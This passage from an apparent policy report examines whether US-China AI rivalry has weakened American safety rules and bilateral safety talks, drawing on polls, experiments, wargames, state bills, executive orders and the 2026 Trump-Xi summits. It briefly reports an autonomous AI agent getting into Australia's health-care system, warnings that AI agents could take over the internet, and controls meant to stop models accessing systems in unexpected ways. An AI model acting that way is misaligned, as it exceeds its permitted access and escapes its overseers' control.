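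Other sponsors asked about the two aims separately. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Guardrails and copyright protection were both more popular than American leadership over China in technology. The coalition had a reason to publicise this result, since it wants stronger copyright protection. The poll also doesn't show which aim people would give up if they had to choose. TechNet, a technology industry group whose members have the opposite interest, promoted a more optimistic poll. *Americans see AI as competitive advantage* (Axios, 2024) reports that three in five adults in that poll said AI would help the United States compete with other countries. The two results can both be true, since someone may think AI helps America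 compete and still want guardrails on it. Fox News, which has no obvious stake in the question, also found that the roughly 1,000 registered voters it polled ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reduce the influence of loaded wording with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between imaginary policies whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they showed pairs of proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries, including just over 2,000 each in the United States and China. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, they could work out how much each one added to a proposal's chances of being chosen.

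Putting safety first helped a proposal most, and across the seven countries people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest, while the Chinese preference was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. People in the five other countries favoured international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Citizens of the two leading AI powers may feel they have more to lose from shared rules. However, no proposal involved falling behind a rival, so the experiment shows that Americans like safety rules but not what they would sacrifice for them.

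Gallup also asked how America should develop its AI. Working with a broad coalition of allies was the most popular option, at 42 percent. Another 19 percent preferred a smaller group of the closest allies, and only 14 percent wanted the United States to work alone. These answers suggest little public support for a closed American programme, though someone whose main aim was to beat China might also welcome allies' help.

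### Experiments on the race message

These polls differ in date, sample and sponsor as well as wording, so comparing them can't show how much mentioning China affects people's answers. Researchers can measure that effect in an experiment by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and then asking them all the same question.

The main example is from 2018, long before most people had used a chatbot. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, researchers at what became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveyed 2,000 American adults that June and published the results in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group read nothing more. The others each read a short news article with one of these messages:

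- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of everyone. The article quoted Stephen Hawking.

According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents had an equal chance of being in any group, so each group had about 500 people. They then said whether they agreed that America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said whether they agreed that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

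Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China made little difference. On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. Many evidently saw no contradiction between the two policies.

The experiment can't rule out that race framing makes the public more hawkish, because even the group that read no article had just been told that an arms race was beginning. If that sentence made people more competitive, it did so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. The two warnings about war also differed in both speaker and argument, so Musk's name may have mattered as much as what the article said. A 2018 Brookings survey, which GovAI cites, suggests that a rival can affect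 opinion. It found Americans divided over using AI in warfare but more supportive if adversaries were developing it.

Few newer experiments, if any, randomly assign messages about China. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the rules that people judged but not what they heard about a rival. There is therefore very little experimental evidence on whether race framing makes the public less willing to accept safety rules. A better experiment would tell one random group that China was close behind, another that it was far behind, and a third nothing about China, then ask everyone about the same rule, such as mandatory safety tests. It would also give some idea of whether support for a national project would survive a Chinese collapse.

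### Officials, legislators and AI researchers

The views of people who might start or staff a national project matter more than the public's, but surveys of these people have concentrated on regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulating AI rose between surveys in 2022 and 2023 and was lower among Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides, who draft much of the country's legislation, wanted a mixture of federal and state AI rules. Neither result shows what these people would give up to stay ahead of China.

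Legislators' speeches are a poor substitute. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes members of both parties using the race to justify very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said the United States was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power plants. Kentucky mines coal, so Barr had a reason to favour coal power even without a race.

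Lundgren and Tallberg provide indirect evidence by separating out an elite of respondents with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs. This group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other people did, and it was more inclined to give authority to governments rather than companies. If officials resemble these respondents, polls of the general public overstate how cautious officials would be and understate their support for government control. But high-earning professionals don't necessarily think like national security officials, and the study covers seven countries rather than Washington.

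The nearest thing to a survey of AI researchers on racing is a petition. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*, citing Bloomberg, says more than 1,100 AI workers from nearly a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged the United States to support international tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A petition attracts people who already agree with it, so it can't show what most of their colleagues think. But this one does show that a crash programme would have to recruit from a workforce with many public doubters. They might join anyway, as most scientists at Los Alamos stayed after the German threat had gone.

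### Simulated crises

Games can put experienced people in a situation that no survey question describes well. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies and decide what to build, whom to trust and what to sign. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The paper reports that races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world, but that international agreements also recurred, as did doubts about whether they would hold. These findings are patterns that facilitators noticed, so they don't show how often real governments would race or cooperate.

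Some of the patterns may come from the game's rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version for eight players, whose roles included the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent. Players developed products from a fixed tree of AI technologies, while a "world chaos" score tracked global instability. The designers wanted to know how relations between the United States and China would affect the technologies that players built, so they made the two countries the leading powers from the start. If the designers also decide which products add to the chaos, players who rush to release those products will find that racing is destabilising. Players can learn from such a game how a race might unfold, but they can't learn whether they would have started one.

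RAND's exercises resemble a White House meeting more closely. Girven writes that RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, each based on one of nine crises involving AGI. The reported total playing time suggests about 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In one series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency*, they acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Another series, about an AI-designed virus, had 119 participants across ten sessions, some of them senior government officials (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

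Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario most relevant to a national AGI project. The scenario, described in Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, begins with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players have to decide what to recommend to the president.

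The players' recommendations depended mainly on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues' summary does not give the number of players on each side.

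Some players favoured cooperation even after learning that China was racing, so a Chinese crash programme would not necessarily lead to an American one. As in the race models, much depended on how decisive a lead would be. Players often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified government data. These measures would help private companies move faster without putting the government in charge of building AGI.

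But the exercise can't show whether China was the dominant motive, because every session began with a Chinese threat. RAND could test this by leaving the Chinese programme out of half the sessions. If players still wanted to support the American company, they would have some other reason. Girven says the exercises are meant to prepare people for a crisis rather than predict one, and six sessions would be too few for a prediction anyway.

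Role-playing also makes it hard to learn about the other side. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), one simulated American government relied on AI and another on people. The AI signalled a preference for minimising confrontation, and the team playing China moved more aggressively against it than against the humans, who had seemed readier to fight. But the Chinese team consisted of Americans, so the result may not show how Beijing would respond to American restraint. The institute warns of "mirror imaging", in which people assume that an opponent thinks as they do. Games in which Americans play Chinese leaders may only reflect what Americans already believe about China.

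Time pressure can also affect the outcome. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that managing a crisis across borders required international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. A president in that position might act alone because an agreement would take too long, even if beating a rival was not the main aim.

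## Whether the race argument has weakened safety rules in the United States

Since 2024, opponents of almost every major American proposal to regulate AI have argued that it would help China. Most voters say they would keep safety rules even at some risk to America's lead, but governors, presidents and members of Congress make the rules, and companies can lobby them directly. It is harder to show that the China argument changed the outcome than that someone used it, because the same rules also cost companies money and raise the question of whether states should regulate AI at all.

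### California's two bills

The first big test was SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

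Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September without mentioning China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor would worry about losing those companies to Texas even without competition from China. Newsom may have had China in mind, but he had little reason to hide it, since politicians in both parties openly make the race argument.

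A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Opponents still cited competition with China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive said a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. DeepSeek's success that January had also made Chinese competition look more serious than in 2024.

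The burden on companies explains the veto of SB 1047 better than fear of China does. That fear should have counted at least as much against SB 53, which became law. The bills differed more in what they asked of companies, since SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. But Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing what had happened to SB 1047, so the campaign against the earlier bill, including its warnings about China, probably helped to make SB 53 milder.

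### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained few binding rules. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists two main categories of them, covering AI developers and cloud companies. The best-known rule required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests.

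Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that described Biden's requirements as a threat to American technological leadership and called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Readers of the new order could easily conclude that Trump had revoked the old one to win the race.

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI long before he did so. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he linked the repeal to a ban on using AI to censor Americans. The 2024 Republican platform said that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Neither gave China as a reason. On the day he revoked the order, Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with technology. He would probably have revoked this one even if nobody had mentioned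 a race. David Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 in defence of the repeal, but R1 came out the same day, so it can't have been the cause.

### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

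The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That count overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But enough Republicans had resisted the ban to defeat it. Some wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on AI imitations of musicians, and many governors objected to losing powers to Washington. Republican leaders then tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but failed again, even though the argument about beating China should have been most persuasive there.

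After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. According to the law firm DWT (2025), his order of December 11, 2025 aimed to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state rules. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by the following March. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected Colorado and California to be the most likely targets. But a president can't repeal a state law, so Trump still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House sent legislators four pages of recommendations asking them to make its policy permanent, according to the blogger treeofwoe (2026) in *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*. Six months later Congress was still deadlocked, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress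 stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until it passed safeguards.

The states meanwhile went further. About a week after Trump's order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act. Starting in January 2027, it will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Hochul softened the act by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois then passed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028. Illinois has thus adopted a rule that the campaign against SB 1047 helped to defeat in 2024, when Newsom vetoed that bill.

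### Ordinary lobbying

Companies would have fought many of these rules even without a foreign rival. Following different laws in every state adds costs for a developer wherever its competitors are. In their 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal rules to override state ones. OpenAI complained about the "patchwork" of state laws and the danger to American leadership in the same passage, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to the company.

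The effect of the race argument is also hard to separate from the effect of campaign money. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates who favour AI and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If a legislator drops a bill after a call from such a fund, the reason could be concern about China or concern about re-election.

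Technology companies had used the same argument against other kinds of regulation. In 2021, twelve former defence and intelligence officials wrote that new antitrust bills would harm America in its contest with China. A Politico investigation, cited by the AI Now Institute, found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against a federal privacy bill the next year. None of these bills became law. But Congress had been failing to pass a general privacy law for many years before anyone talked about an AI race, and its failure to pass an AI safety law may have the same ordinary causes.

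### Would deregulation make America safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to win the race makes a country less secure. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation would last, safety rules would slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first would outweigh the dangers of deploying AI in a hurry.

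Abiri disputes the first assumption with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

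Some of these figures overstate how quickly China caught up. Abiri notes that the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. But two models that both score close to the maximum will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. Still, most experts think the United States leads by some months, which is too short a lead to justify a permanent loss of safeguards.

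For the second assumption, Abiri relies mainly on studies of environmental rules. One review found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead companies to invent cleaner technology. The comparison to AI is weaker than it looks because carmakers compete for decades, so a small cost rarely decides which of them survive. A delay of a few weeks might matter if two countries were very close to AGI.

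The third part of the argument, that some dangers threaten Americans whichever country leads in AI, is the most persuasive. For example, if the government stopped requiring checks on orders for synthetic DNA, a terrorist using an AI model might find it easier to make a virus, and an American lead in AI would not protect the victims. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation to be the main dangers at first, followed by biological weapons and eventually by AGI that nobody can control.

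The best reply is that each month counts precisely because leads are short. If AGI set off an intelligence explosion, even a three-month lead might be decisive, and scores from 2025 chatbots would be weak evidence about that. American rules also mainly restrain American companies. A Chinese developer could still publish a free model with the same dangerous abilities, and the United States would then bear the burden of the rules but get only part of the benefit. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) made a more commercial version of this argument in June, warning that new limits on releasing models could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling competing models.

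Chinese companies do face rules, though. Abiri writes that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, apparently to help the industry, but kept mandatory security assessments. The reply is also much stronger against some American rules than others. Publishing a safety framework takes a few employees some weeks. A government test before release delays the sale of a finished model, but the developer can keep training the next one. A ban on training models above a certain size would directly slow the race to AGI, and someone who believed that a few months could decide the world's future would have a serious reason to oppose it.

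### How security concerns can support caution

Rivalry with China can also be a reason for safety rules. The clearest example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Securing the weights keeps a Chinese company from copying an American model and criminals from misusing it, so people who otherwise disagree about AI policy can support it. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

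Officials who care about security also want to know what a model can do before anyone else finds out. This was the main subject of the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). It treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

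The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* begins by attributing America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump kept testing voluntary and explicitly ruled out a licensing system. Just Security points out that he could not legally have created one unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

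Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure on Fable as a ban on its use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials agreed to a general release in early July. By mid-July they had started deciding which companies would get early access to new models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government was approving releases, but few people outside the White House seem to have believed this. The Center for American Progress, a liberal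 think tank, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation.

The action against Anthropic may also have been revenge. The administration had been fighting the company since February over military uses of Claude, and the Center for American Progress thinks this history leaves little reason to trust the official motive, though it accepts that another government might have done the same. OpenAI's case makes pure revenge less likely, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats it as showing that officials were not singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, so its cooperation was hardly voluntary. Officials may also have had mixed reasons for acting against Anthropic and better ones in OpenAI's case.

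The government restricted two of America's leading AI companies during what it called a race, even though RANE's warning about handing China a victory was available to officials. They probably feared what foreign hackers could do with the models more than the sales American companies would lose.

This kind of caution has limits. Guarding a model doesn't make it obey its developer, and an uncontrollable model could do harm inside a laboratory before anyone tried to export it. Security also gives officials a reason to keep their tests secret, which prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026)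 said it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

They also can't tell whether officials are using the tests for another purpose. The James Madison Institute, which opposes government vetting of models, warns that a president could demand political concessions in return for permission to release one. It also cites China, though as an example of government control rather than as a competitor, and warns that the US government could come to resemble China's, which decides what AI products citizens may use.

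The framework, as far as is known, has one exemption that is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities. American companies can release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, without a review. An open model would be more useful to a foreign hacker than an equally capable closed one, because nobody could withdraw it later. The exemption makes more sense if officials wanted American open models to compete with the cheap Chinese ones that are popular worldwide. It may do little harm while the best open models lag behind the closed ones, but it is a fairly clear example of commercial competition narrowing a safety measure.

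### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Trump refused because he didn't want to lose America's lead to China, ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Trump's allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving.

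Trump's refusal is probably the best evidence that the race argument has blocked a safety measure. He gave China as his reason. Pressure from these three companies can't explain the refusal, because they were asking for the opposite, and states' rights were not at issue. He may also have had other reasons, such as protecting an investment boom or his reputation as the president who made America dominant in AI. He also distrusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was the most prominent supporter of slowing down.

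AI companies had helped to make the race argument that the president used against them. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress that pausing American AI would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By the time the companies' leaders wanted to slow down, the president had his own reasons to believe their earlier argument.

Two weeks later, the administration accepted a milder form of caution. On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and presents it as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Trump called it "morally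 binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines. Each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a concern about losing control of AI that has little to do with China.

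The deadlines give the Accord some substance, but a company that misses them will break no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the agreement "nonbinding". The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had drafted a stronger alternative, an order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but that the order had stalled.

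### Which rules have advanced

The table lists the main proposals roughly in order of how much they would slow the development of more powerful models. The middle column is based on judgment, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Measure | Likely effect on development | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents | Very small | In force in California; starts in New York in January 2027 |
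| Regular outside audits | Small | Required in Illinois from 2028; voluntary under the Accord |
| Government tests before release | Small, though sales may start later | Voluntary, with open American models exempt |
| Keeping dangerous models from foreign users | Small, and may protect the lead | Government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks |
| SB 1047's full set of duties | Moderate | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
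| A coordinated slowdown | Large, by design | Trump refused it in September 2026 |

Rules that protect an American lead, or at least don't threaten it, have done much better than rules that would slow development. We would expect this if the race argument mattered, but ordinary lobbying would produce nearly the same result, because rules that slow development usually also cost companies more.

Two of the cases help separate the explanations. Officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's models because they saw a security threat, even though the controls were expensive for the company. Trump refused the slowdown even though three of the companies that would have borne much of its cost supported it. In both cases, the effect on America's position against foreign rivals explains the decision better than the cost to the companies does. However, these are only two cases, and both involve the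 same president in the same four months.

The state laws are good evidence that the race argument doesn't always succeed, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. Some legislators may have decided against writing a stricter bill because they expected to lose an argument about China, and those bills wouldn't appear in any list of vetoes and votes. Counting every speech that mentions China would overstate the argument's influence, because lobbyists cite China in support of whatever they already want.

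We could learn more from records of how drafts changed, and the most promising case is Trump's order on testing. According to the opinion site American Courant, he had an earlier draft ready in May 2026 but withdrew it on May 21. That draft would have given the government 90 days with each new model, while the version he signed on June 2 allowed 30. If his advisers cut the time by two-thirds because they feared what Chinese companies would do in the extra 60 days, the race argument weakened the rule, but it was ordinary lobbying if they did so because OpenAI and Anthropic complained about lost sales.

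## Whether rivalry has blocked safety talks between Washington and Beijing

Rivalry has not blocked safety talks between Washington and Beijing altogether, but nothing the two governments have announced would slow either country's work on more powerful models. In September 2026, President Trump's officials were negotiating with China about AI safety while he was refusing to slow AI down for fear of losing to China. He and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings between May and November, and they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

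### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts led by one White House official and one State Department official, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this diplomacy modest. The most significant was a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up much, since the agreement did not affect the race for better models and neither country was known to want AI deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

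Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds this remarkable given how fast AI was advancing and how many incidents involved frontier systems. Race framing may have contributed, but the same period included a change of American president and a tariff war, either of which could have interrupted talks on almost any subject.

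Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned their growing competition over technology.

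### The September summit in Washington

Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry called these discussions the "first dialogue on AI" within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Having officials who mainly handled tariffs restart the talks probably made the talks easier to arrange, but trade negotiators are not obviously the right people to judge whether a model is out of control.

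The day before Trump and Xi met, two leading American AI executives asked the UN Security Council for more caution. *AI arms race takes centre stage* (Ghobrial, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI considered even a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that, without a slowdown, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

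Trump rejected new safeguards on the morning of the summit. He posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He was partly right about China. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi wants AI kept under human control and wants the two countries to prevent its misuse together, but he does not propose slowing it down. Still, Xi wanted more cooperation than Trump's post suggested. He told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls.

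Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a brief formal agreement on AI as its seventh item. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but Xinhua's list does not connect it to AI.

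The White House called the first item the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology. Xinhua's English list, however, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names hardly matters in itself, but the channel will depend on the two governments using words such as "incident" in the same way. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

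These gaps could matter soon. In the week of the summit, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an autonomous OpenAI agent had got into the country's health-care system. If an American company's agent got into a hospital network in Guangzhou, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing, how quickly, and how much to reveal about the model. Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion first might well take it for an attack.

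A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side blamed the lack of detail on a shortage of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposes that in November the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. Agreeing on the consequences would be hardest, since reporting an accident can also show a rival what a country's models can do.

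The commentary is fairly optimistic and describes the prospects for cooperation as better than a few months earlier. It also includes a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could build trust and a framework with China first if the federal government moved slowly. A state can't make treaties, but it could exchange testing methods or compare reporting rules. California already requires incident reports from its largest developers.

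On September 29 the Chinese foreign ministry repeated its interest in the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had rejected calls for cooperation despite the progress at the summit, while also announcing the White House Accord with American companies. In September he had said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remark about the Department of Justice suggests he also thought existing law was enough, a view he could have held without any foreign rival.

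### Shenzhen and military decisions

Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human judgment. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, though he had "no illusions" about their differences.

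Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. They took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. At the meeting Xi again called for cooperation on AI safety and for human control of AI, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The restrictions evidently did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, though they may have limited what Xi was willing to offer.

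Only the American side has reported the most specific result of the meeting. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. Xi may have accepted the idea in conversation without regarding it as a commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

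Bessent's wording could describe two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". If an officer ordered a thousand drones into a battle and the drones chose their own targets, that might break a rule about any military decision, but it would satisfy one that only requires a human to launch the operation. The difference matters to the Pentagon, which had fought Anthropic over autonomous weapons earlier in the year.

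Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He evidently saw no conflict between limiting how armies use AI and trying to build better AI than China.

### Whether the dialogue has met

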